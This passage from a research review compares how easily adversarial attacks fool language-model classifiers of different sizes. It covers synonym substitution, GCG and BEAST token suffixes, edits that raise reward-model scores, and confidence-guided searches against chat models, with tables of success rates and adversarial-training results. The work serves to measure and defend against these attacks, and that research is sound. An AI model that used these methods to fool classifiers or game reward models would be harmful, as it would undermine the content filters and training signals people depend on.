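| T5, 11 billion | 66.0 or 47.5 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
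| OPT, 125 million | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT, 350 million | 19.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 16.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 16.4 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

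Size helped T5 most on the two topic datasets, AG News and DBPedia, where the attack's success rate fell with each increase in model size. For OPT on IMDB, the rate also fell with each increase, but only from 23.0% to 15.0%, so a hundredfold increase in size prevented about a third of the successful attacks. If that trend continued, the attack would still succeed on about 10% of the examples that an OPT model with 1.3 trillion parameters classified correctly.

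On SST-2, by contrast, the attack's success rate against T5 rose from 73% at 60 million parameters to 94% at 770 million, and the attack still succeeded more often against the largest model than the smallest. On MRPC, T5 was most robust at 770 million parameters and less robust at larger sizes. The largest OPT model was the least robust of its family on SST-2. The two Llama models differed by less than four points on every dataset, and the larger one did worse on three of the five.

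Uneven fine-tuning may explain some of these exceptions. The T5 model with 770 million parameters had a clean accuracy of only 87.4% on SST-2, below the 90.8% of the smallest T5. The 220-million-parameter model, which did worst under attack on IMDB, also had the lowest clean accuracy there. But the largest OPT model had a clean accuracy of 96.6% on SST-2, so poor training probably doesn't explain its result.

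Yang and colleagues suggest that the gradients of larger models identify influential words more precisely, which helps the attacker. If so, the attack's strength varies with the model it targets, and the success rate depends on that strength as well as on the model's robustness.

On IMDB, SST-2 and MRPC, the attack's success rate differs much more between model families than between model sizes. T5 with 3 billion parameters and OPT with 2.7 billion are nearly the same size, but the attack succeeded on 64% of IMDB texts for T5 and 17% for OPT. On SST-2, the rates were 84% and 11%. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoders are more robust than encoder-decoders. The topic datasets don't support this, because the same two models are about equal on AG News, and T5 does better on DBPedia. T5 is also the only encoder-decoder in the study, and its pretraining differs from that of the other two families.

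### Conflicting figures for the largest T5

The table gives two IMDB figures for the largest T5 because the paper contradicts itself. The main results list an attack success rate of 66.0%, but a later comparison with Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions on over a thousand tasks, lists 47.5% for the same model. The main table's T5 row matches the later table's Flan-T5 row on all four measures. Yang and colleagues left the contradiction in the version for a workshop at KDD 2024, a data-mining conference.

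They may have copied the Flan-T5 row into the main table by mistake, in which case T5 continued to improve from 3 to 11 billion parameters. Or they may have swapped the two labels in the later table. That would fit the clean accuracies better, since Flan-T5 had higher clean accuracy than T5 at the three sizes just below but is two points behind at 11 billion in the later table. The figures alone are not enough to tell what happened.

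The AG News result for the same model is also inconsistent. A clean accuracy of 92.1% and an accuracy under attack of 84.7% imply a success rate of 8%, not 15.3%. The reported accuracy under attack is exactly 100% minus the reported success rate, so someone probably forgot to account for the texts the model had already misclassified. The downward trend on AG News holds with either figure.

### Instruction tuning, heads and cheaper training

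Yang and colleagues ran several further comparisons on IMDB. The table gives the success rates for T5 and Flan-T5 in per cent, with the labels as published.

| Parameters | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| 220 million | 94.6 | 88.6 |
| 770 million | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| 3 billion | 64.4 | 74.9 |
| 11 billion | 47.5 | 66.0 |

Flan-T5 was easier to attack at four of the five sizes, or three if the values in the last row are swapped. Yang and colleagues think its instruction tuning included tasks similar to IMDB, which made the model better at identifying the words that matter and let the attacker find those words from its gradients. They did not test this explanation. Even so, the result suggests that more training on general tasks may not make a classifier robust.

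They also fine-tuned OPT with a classification head. The next table compares its success rates with those of the models that answer in words.

| OPT parameters | Without a head | With a head |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| 350 million | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| 13 billion | 15.0 | 16.4 |

The head raised the clean accuracy of the two smallest models by 5 to 6 points but made them easier to attack. This agrees with the results for prompt-based fine-tuning of RoBERTa, where a random head seemed to damage pretrained features. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that DeepFool finds a good direction more easily through a final layer with only two outputs. If so, the head helps this attack without necessarily weakening the model.

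LoRA and lower precision made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. For T5 with 770 million parameters, the rate was 83.1% with LoRA and 83.5% without it, and for the two OPT models tested, it also changed by less than half a point. With weights stored as 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, the rate stayed between 81.3% and 83.1% for T5 and between 18.2% and 18.7% for OPT. These memory-saving methods are therefore unlikely to have distorted the main results, although Yang and colleagues checked this only on IMDB and on models with at most 2.7 billion parameters.

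### A robust model or a weak attack

The share of words that the attack replaced gives some indication of whether OPT is robust or the attacker searched badly. On IMDB, the attack replaced 14.1% of words for T5 with 3 billion parameters and 4.0% for OPT with 2.7 billion, or roughly 39 and 11 words in an average review. On the short sentences of SST-2, it replaced about four words for T5 and one for OPT.

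A model that is harder to fool normally forces the attacker to change more words, as BERT did with TextFooler. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa. Attacks that succeeded with one to three changes were most common against the BiLSTM, and those with four or more were most common against RoBERTa. Against OPT, however, the attack had few successes and changed few words, as one would expect if it worked only on the most fragile texts and soon ran out of useful replacements on the rest.

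But real robustness could produce the same combination. When Meng and Wattenhofer trained classifiers against their attack, the share of replaced words rose and then fell, while the success rate kept dropping. They think the model first learned to resist texts with many changes, so the attacks that still succeeded needed only a few.

Results from a related attack make OPT's low attack success rates harder to accept. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) used another version of the geometry attack on BERT. It took candidates from BERT's own predictions, required a similarity of 0.5 and replaced at most 20 words. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 86.2% of AG News texts. The two versions differ too much for a direct comparison with OPT's 23.0% and 25.9%. But OPT's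 smallest model is about the size of BERT and had no defence either, so differences between the attacks probably explain much of the 60 to 75 point gap.

Decoders also show no such advantage when researchers use the same attacks on them as on encoders. In Turbal and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler and A2T succeeded on an average of 44% of texts for GPT-2, a decoder similar in size to the smallest OPT, and 47% for BERT.

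IMDB reviews are longer than AG News texts and give the attacker more words to change, and the earlier geometry attacks fooled both CNNs and BERT more often on IMDB. For all six OPT models and both Llama models, the attack succeeded less often on IMDB than on AG News, which could happen if it stopped before using the extra words. Running TextFooler on the same models, or raising N until the success rate stops growing, would show how much of their apparent robustness is real.

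The comparison may also be unfair to T5. One altered review that fooled it contains "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders", where the original had "messed up". The paper presents this restaurant review as an example from IMDB, which contains film reviews. In an MRPC example for OPT, the attack changed about a third of the words and replaced "culvert" with "drains" in one sentence and "septic" in the other. MRPC tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, so these changes can alter the right answer.

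Yang and colleagues don't report checking whether people still label the attacked texts correctly. When Meng and Wattenhofer checked this for the original attack, people's accuracy fell only from 92% to 90% on IMDB, where the attack changed about 3% of the words, but from 90% to 81% on AG News, where it changed about 15%. The attack on T5 changed 17% to 19% of the words on AG News, so some of T5's errors there may not be real errors.

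The doubts about OPT affect comparisons between model families more than comparisons within a family. As OPT grew from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the share of words replaced on IMDB rose from 3.7% to 6.7% while the attack's success rate fell, so larger OPT models were probably somewhat more robust to this attack.

### Other comparisons of size

Other studies of fine-tuned models have found a weaker effect of size or none. When Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned models without an extra round, the attacks succeeded slightly more often on average against the larger BERT than the smaller one, and about equally often against both sizes of RoBERTa. For GPT-2, the average success rate was 44% at 117 million parameters, 41% at 345 million and 44% at 762 million. These averages, from their results table, do not show the decrease with size for BERT or the increase for GPT-2 that Turbal and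 colleagues describe.

A 2024 revision of *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compares a BiLSTM with about a million parameters, BERT, and Google's Gemma decoders with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The classifiers detect unreliable content such as propaganda and rumours. Six of the eight attacks mainly replace words, one alters characters and one rewrites whole sentences. If an altered text changes the model's answer, its score is its similarity to the original in meaning multiplied by its similarity in spelling; otherwise it scores zero. An attack's score is the average over all texts, so an attack that fooled the model on 80% of texts, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.95, would score about 0.53.

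The table shows the score of the most successful attack on each model, so a lower score is better for the classifier. Untargeted attacks are meant to cause any wrong answer, while targeted attacks are meant to get unreliable content classified as credible.

| Task and type of attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly partisan news, untargeted | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
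| Highly partisan news, targeted | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda, untargeted | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Propaganda, targeted | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking, untargeted | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fact checking, targeted | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Rumours, targeted | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, which had no pretraining, was the most vulnerable model in all eight comparisons. Increasing model size beyond BERT's did not consistently improve robustness. The larger Gemma did better than the smaller one in five of the eight comparisons, but BERT also did better than the larger Gemma in five, sometimes by very little. The paper suggests that smaller models may be the better choice where attackers are active. That goes too far for partisan news, where the largest model was clearly the hardest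 to attack.

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably more robust on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Under BAE, smaller models often did as well as larger ones from the same family, and in several runs a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters lost much more accuracy than smaller versions. This is weaker evidence about classifiers because MMLU is a different task from the ones above.

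### What adversarial training adds

Yang and colleagues did not adversarially train any of their models. Meng and colleagues adversarially trained BERT, with new altered texts in every batch. They also tried pretraining BERT for robustness. In this pretraining, BERT learns without labels to match each text with an altered version, which the attack makes as hard to match as possible. The table gives the success rate of their geometry attack in per cent.

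| Training of BERT | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 86.2 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 79.6 |
| Matching task, then standard fine-tuning | 76.5 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| Adversarial training | 20.7 | 38.8 | 51.4 | 13.9 |
| Matching task, then adversarial training | 18.7 | 35.6 | 48.7 | 12.4 |

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by 47 to 66 points and clean accuracy by less than one point. The extra pretraining helped much less, even though it used altered texts from the same attack. This may be because adversarial training brought the vectors of original and altered texts closer together. On AG News, it reduced their average distance from 2.4 to 0.7, while the extra pretraining reduced it only to 1.8.

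These gains are largest against the attack used in training. Adversarial training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1% on AG News, but only from 99.0% to 75.3% on IMDB. The AG News reduction required no increase in model size, whereas T5 needed about 180 times as many parameters for a similar proportional reduction under Yang and colleagues' version of the attack. Experiments on Pythia and Qwen2.5 test whether larger models also gain this much from adversarial training, though mostly with attacks that append tokens instead of replacing words.

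## Pythia and Qwen2.5 across sizes, with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 to 14 billion. Increasing size alone made the models harder to attack on only some tasks, while adversarial training helped at every size.

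The attacks in this study append a short string of tokens to a text instead of substituting words, so their success rates can't be compared with those of TextFooler or the attack on OPT. But this is the most controlled study of model size so far, and it includes the adversarial training that Yang and colleagues left out.

### Models, tasks and attacks

The Pythia models are decoders that share one design and the same pretraining text of about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models perform much better, but their pretraining is less well documented and probably varied with size. Howe and colleagues gave every model a classification head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples per task.

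The six tasks were IMDB, a spam filter for emails (Spam), and four less common ones. In two of these, Helpful and Harmless, the model decides which of two conversations shows the better AI assistant. In PasswordMatch, it checks whether two strings are equal, and in WordLength, it decides which of two words is longer. Clean accuracy was above 85% for every model on every task except Helpful and Harmless, where no model reached 75%.

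The simplest of the three attacks, RandomToken, appends ten random tokens and draws new ones until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a 25-token string one token at a time. At each step, it tries seven continuations of each of its seven partial strings and keeps the seven most damaging of the resulting 49.

The strongest attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), is white-box and, like fast gradient projection, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would do the most damage. It adds ten tokens to the text and replaces only those. In each step, it shortlists 256 tokens for each position, tests 128 versions of the text that each change one token, and keeps the most damaging version. One attacked work email ends with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and several more fragments.

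Such strings rarely change the correct label, because the whole original text is still there. Howe and colleagues confirmed this by checking a sample of texts by hand, and two of the tasks are designed so that the label can't change. The errors are therefore more clearly genuine mistakes than many of those caused by synonym attacks.

### Size without a defence

On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of texts against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. But on Spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. The attack ran for ten steps on IMDB and Spam but only two on WordLength, so success rates can be compared only within each task.

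Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and partly to Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of which larger models generated.

The classification head may explain some of the improvement among the smallest Pythia models, since adding a head made only the smallest OPT models clearly easier to attack.

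Attack success also depended on how much compute the attacker spent. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute, the results roughly fit

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of texts, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the attacker then spends ten times as much. With a = 1, the success rate rises to 53%, and with a = 0.5 only to 26%. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra compute helped the attacker less, but the trend went the other way for Pythia on Spam under BEAST.

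### The adversarial training loop

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the Pythia models and the Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the 20,000 unaltered training texts. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and those with a high loss.
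3. Train the model on these 1,000 examples, save a copy and start the next round.

The first round uses 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones, and from the fourth round on, 80% of the examples are attacked. The number of attack steps also rises from 8 to 64 during training, because a weak attack soon stops finding errors.

After five rounds of adversarial training, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. More rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. The defence also worked against a 128-step attack, twice as long as any used in training. On IMDB, increasing model size alone produced a similar drop, but this took about 1,500 times as many parameters, and the attack was much weaker.

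### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. Much of this is because they were more robust before the training began. Within each family, models of all sizes improved at about the same rate.

Howe and colleagues found that larger models used examples more efficiently than smaller ones during adversarial training, but used compute less efficiently. As a hypothetical example, suppose each round of training halves the odds of a successful attack, and the target is a success rate below 5%. A small model that starts at 95% needs nine rounds, while a large one that starts at 50% needs five. If the large model has 100 times as many parameters, each round takes about 100 times as much compute. The large model therefore needs fewer examples but uses 5 × 100 / 9, or about 56, times as much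 compute.

The training schedule may exaggerate the larger models' advantage in sample efficiency. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and five for the largest. Over each schedule, the attack grows from 8 to 64 steps. By their formula, the largest model trains against 64-step attacks in round five, while the smallest trains against attacks of about 13 steps. Some of the difference per round could therefore come from the stronger attacks.

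Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from the Pythia experiments, following a plan fixed in advance. If N is the number of parameters, the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as

$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training. Its pretraining costs ten times as much, since all Pythia models saw the same amount of text, so the defence takes up a smaller share of the total. Canale notes that the training recipe varied with size, which makes the exponent less certain than the interval suggests.

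Most of this compute probably goes into finding attacked examples. Even an eight-step attack on 200 texts tests about 205,000 candidate versions, while the model trains on only 1,000 examples per round. Howe and colleagues point out that methods that shift internal vectors, such as PGD and FreeLB, find such examples with less compute. They think these methods might change the balance between attackers and defenders.

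### The balance between attackers and defenders

To measure this balance, Howe and colleagues compared the compute D spent on adversarial training with the compute A that an attacker must spend per text to succeed on 2% of texts. On logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie roughly on a line with slope s, which means

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

All the slopes were below 1, so if both sides doubled their compute, the attack's success rate would rise above 2%. With a slope of 1, it would stay at 2%. For example, if the slope were 0.5 (an invented value) and the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would need only √2, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep succeeding on 2% of texts. Doubling the attacker's compute would therefore raise the success rate. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker would need only 32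 times as much to keep the success rate at 2%.

Attacks can take more total compute than the defence even when the slope is below 1, because the defender runs adversarial training once but the attacker has to attack each text separately. On Spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced GCG's success rate from 50% to under 10%, for an attacker who spent 0.0001% of pretraining compute per email. Attacking ten emails would therefore take as much compute as the adversarial training.

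The slopes also describe models of a fixed size. On the same graph, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so an attacker needs more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If this continues, a defender who increases both model size and adversarial training could eventually make attacks require more compute than the defence.

Canale's exponent helps explain how this could happen. Each attack step on a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much compute, because the attacker has to run that model. If the number of steps stays the same, the attacker's compute rises tenfold and the compute for adversarial training only fourfold. The slope across sizes is then about 1.7, even though it is below 1 for each model.

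This argument leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model and run it on every text. It also depends on attackers using methods that need more compute against larger models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chat models to make them produce harmful answers. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed for a 50% success rate 20-fold for GCG, but less than threefold for an attack that uses ready-made prompts and needs little compute. The trend may not continue beyond 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest Pythia model. Defenders can also spend compute on extra reasoning at answer time, but only with models that write out their answers.

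### Other attacks and other positions

A deployed classifier will face attacks its developers did not train it against. The table summarises how well Howe and colleagues' adversarial training carried over to such attacks, mostly for Pythia.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, end of text | BEAST, end of text | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| RandomToken, end of text | GCG, end of text | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models; larger ones gained less |
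| GCG, end of text | GCG, 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, end of text | GCG, start of text | No size was reliably protected |

Larger models resisted the attack better when the added tokens were moved a short way into the text. This varied by task, as even small models resisted it on Spam, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model did not on Harmless. The defence failed at every size when the tokens were placed at the start, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

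The failure at the start of the text suggests that the models had learned, at least in part, to discount odd tokens near the end. That helps little against synonyms, which can appear anywhere and look normal. The success rates below 5% are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would withstand a word-substitution attack.

The finding about size carries over better, because size trends under synonym attacks are also uneven. Adversarial training helps against both kinds of attack too, but the evidence for word substitution comes from much smaller models. The largest adversarially trained model in the synonym experiments described so far was BGE-M3, with 567 million parameters. These studies did not test whether a decoder with billions of parameters would gain as much from training against synonyms as Pythia did from training against appended tokens.

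### Reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study attacks that are closer to word substitution. The targets are models that score texts, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to give better ones. The attacker edits a reply that people rejected until it scores higher than the one they preferred.

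One of their attacks replaces words with candidates from ModernBERT, a recent encoder, much as BERT-Attack and BAE use candidates from BERT. But the candidates need not be synonyms, and Tamber and colleagues did not test an attack that uses a synonym list. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attack on a search model turns a passage about trees into one about coffee and poisoning. The altered passage may therefore deserve a higher score.

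The table shows attack success rates in per cent for three reward models of different sizes, with the average number of edits in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 edits. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens, as GCG does, but throughout the text.

| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
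| 1 billion | 86.0 (198) | 86.3 (230) | 95.0 (111) |
| 3 billion | 57.3 (347) | 68.3 (308) | 89.7 (180) |
| 8 billion | 84.0 (215) | 88.0 (166) | 93.7 (118) |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to all three attacks, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred reply and succeeds if the score rises. Its success rate grew with model size, from 0.46% to 2.01%. All three models were trained on the same 26 million comparisons of replies, but the largest was built on a different version of Llama from the other two, so size is not the only difference. With only three models, the middle one's greater robustness could also come from something particular to one of them.

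Adversarial training had a clearer effect. Tamber and colleagues trained another 3-billion-parameter reward model against gradient-guided swaps. At the highest training strength, the success rate of those swaps fell from 95.3% to 42.0%. Word replacement still succeeded on 89.7% of texts, down from 99.3%, but it needed an average of 140 edits instead of 49. The model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell by only half a point.

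The high success rates partly reflect a very thorough search, which tests 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. A smaller search can make a defence look far better than it is. In a test with simple edits against a search model, adversarial training appeared to lower the success rate from 72% to 9%, but with the thorough search it lowered the rate from nearly 100% to only 78%. The search used in the attack on OPT may also have been too small.

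### Interference between features

Larger models may also have more information to store, which could explain why size helps so little. Many researchers think a network represents each feature of its input, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. Networks appear to represent more features than these vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so changing one feature also affects others.

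Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attackers can exploit this interference. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. When the network reads feature j from its internal vector h, it gets

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. Suppose, for example, that "positive" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal" has roughly (−0.3, 0.95). A synonym that makes a review more formal by 1 lowers its "positive" reading by 0.3, although the opinion has not changed. Four such synonyms lower the reading by 1.2, which is enough to flip a positive prediction with a margin of 1. Few features are active at once in ordinary texts, so the interference usually stays small, but an attacker can search for unusual combinations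 in which it adds up.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When they added classes without adding dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The attacks PGD found pointed close to the directions the theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

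The number of dimensions a network uses matters more than the number it has. In an image classifier with 384-dimensional vectors, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variation from 29 to 6. The correlation between the predicted interference and the effects of real attacks then rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

If the same holds for language models, size should help only if the number of usable dimensions grows faster than the number of features. If a model had vectors four times as wide but also represented four times as many features, the features would be just as crowded. This is an extrapolation, because Stevinson and colleagues tested only artificial networks and image classifiers, not language models.

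The superposition theory is also harder to apply to a task with two classes, such as Spam. The directions for two classes easily fit into a vector with hundreds of dimensions, so the interference would have to come from features in earlier layers, for which Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results. They say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessarily the cause in every case. The theory also doesn't explain by itself why larger Pythia models were more robust on IMDB but not on Spam.

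## Chat models used as classifiers without fine-tuning

A chat model that is only prompted has had no training on the task, adversarial or otherwise, so any robustness has to come from its size and general training.

In published tests, word changes altered from about 1% to more than 40% of these models' answers. Much of this range is due to differences between the tests. The low figures come mostly from random edits and from texts designed to fool a different model. Attacks that search for words that mislead the chat model itself alter more answers, even when the search is small.

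### Texts designed to fool another model

The easiest test reuses old adversarial texts, as AdvGLUE, the fixed set of altered texts from the few-shot experiments described earlier, does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *TF-Attack* that such a test can reveal little. They ran BERT-Attack on IMDB reviews against five models, then tried each set of altered reviews on the other models and on ChatGPT. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In it, LLaMA is a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and Baichuan is a Chinese large language model.

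| Texts designed for | Tried on ChatGPT | On BERT | On LLaMA | On Baichuan | On CNN | On LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.6 | 91.0 | 8.7 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| LLaMA | 16.2 | 16.6 | 86.1 | 27.2 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| Baichuan | 14.8 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 89.3 | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| CNN | 11.2 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 94.7 | 17.3 |
| LSTM | 14.4 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 22.9 | 94.1 |

Texts designed to fool other models fooled ChatGPT only 11% to 16% of the time, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is robust. Such texts fooled BERT at a similar rate, 13% to 18%, while texts designed for BERT fooled it 91% of the time. The experiment didn't attack ChatGPT directly, so the success rate of a direct attack could be anywhere between the low rate for texts designed for other models and the 91% measured on BERT.

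Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the order in which the attack replaces words. In their example, removing single words from a sentence showed that BERT relied heavily on a few of them, while LLaMA's scores were nearly the same whichever word was removed. An attack that follows BERT's ranking therefore makes many changes that have little effect on LLaMA.

Their own method uses ChatGPT to rank the words in a text by importance, so the ranking doesn't depend on the target model. The resulting texts fooled ChatGPT in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the model they were designed for. These texts can also contain typos, deleted words and paraphrased sentences, so the gain doesn't come from synonyms alone. People correctly labeled 79% of the altered IMDB reviews, compared with 88% of the originals.

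When run directly against LLaMA, BERT-Attack succeeded on 86% of IMDB reviews and TextFooler on 83%. Yang and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of only 13.5% against a fine-tuned Llama model of the same size on the same dataset. Their low figures are probably due in large part to a weak attack.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tried adversarial training, apparently on the same LLaMA model, by adding their altered texts to the training data. Their attack's success rate fell from 86.1% to 70.2% on IMDB and from 89.7% to 68.6% on SST-2. On AG News, it fell only from 77.1% to 75.3%, while clean accuracy dropped by ten points. Training on a fixed set of altered texts gave uneven results for BERT too, so a model of this size can probably gain more from adversarial training than these figures show.

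### Random edits

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on edits that were not chosen to fool any model. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of small change to texts from several tasks, with about 100 texts for each kind. For the classification tasks, people then checked that each edit was fluent and decided whether the correct answer had changed.

"Concept" edits are the closest to word substitution. They replace words with synonyms, but also with broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words. One turns "they were tasty" into "they were a real treat", and another replaces "crack" with "vibble". The table gives the percentage of texts on which a concept edit made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are small fine-tuned models, and the other five are prompted. Llama 3.1 is the 405-billion-parameter version.

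| Model | Sentiment (SST-2) | Contradictions in a dialogue | Whom a pronoun refers to | Names of people, places, etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| T5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

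The prompted models did slightly better on sentiment, but with 100 texts the gap between GPT-5 and BERT could easily be due to chance. On pronouns, all five prompted models did worse than all three fine-tuned ones. Claude 3.5's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 18% of the texts. Having thousands of times more parameters than BERT evidently doesn't make a model steadier on every task.

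This test of random edits is a weak measure of robustness. The edits changed only 6% of BERT's sentiment answers, yet in Wang and Lin's experiments TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on the same dataset to 6.6%. GPT-5's score of 1% is therefore almost no evidence of how it would withstand an attack that searches for damaging substitutions.

Otmakhova and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, but on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) rather than classification. Robustness clearly improved from 8 to 70 billion parameters but did not improve further at 405 billion. Concept edits changed whether the answer was right on 12% of problems at 8 billion parameters, 1% at 70 billion and 5% at 405 billion. The averages over 13 kinds of edit were 10.8%, 4.2% and 5.5%.

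They conclude that size helps only with superficial changes such as spelling. Their results for concept edits don't quite fit that conclusion, because these edits affect meaning and the larger models handled them much better than the smallest. The negation results fit well, since even the largest model was unstable on 18% of problems when an edit added a "not" that changed the solution, compared with 22% for the smallest.

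### Searches that use the model's stated confidence

TextFooler and similar attacks rely on the probability of each class, but chat services often return only text. The lack of probabilities can slow an attacker without making the classifier any safer, as with the voting defences described earlier.

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, use the model's stated confidence in place of the missing probabilities. Their attacker swaps in a synonym, asks the model how confident it is in its answer, and keeps the synonym if the confidence falls. Otherwise it tries another. The synonyms come from the counter-fitted vectors, and the altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

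The tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, on 500 texts per dataset. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Three of the attacks compared don't use the model's confidence. In one, the model itself rewrites the text with synonyms, up to 20 times. The other two, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, start from a heavily altered text that fools the model and then make it more like the original. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are attack success rates.

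| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Model's own rewriting | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Guided by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 90.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3, AG News | 61.6 | 0.3 | 19.4 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
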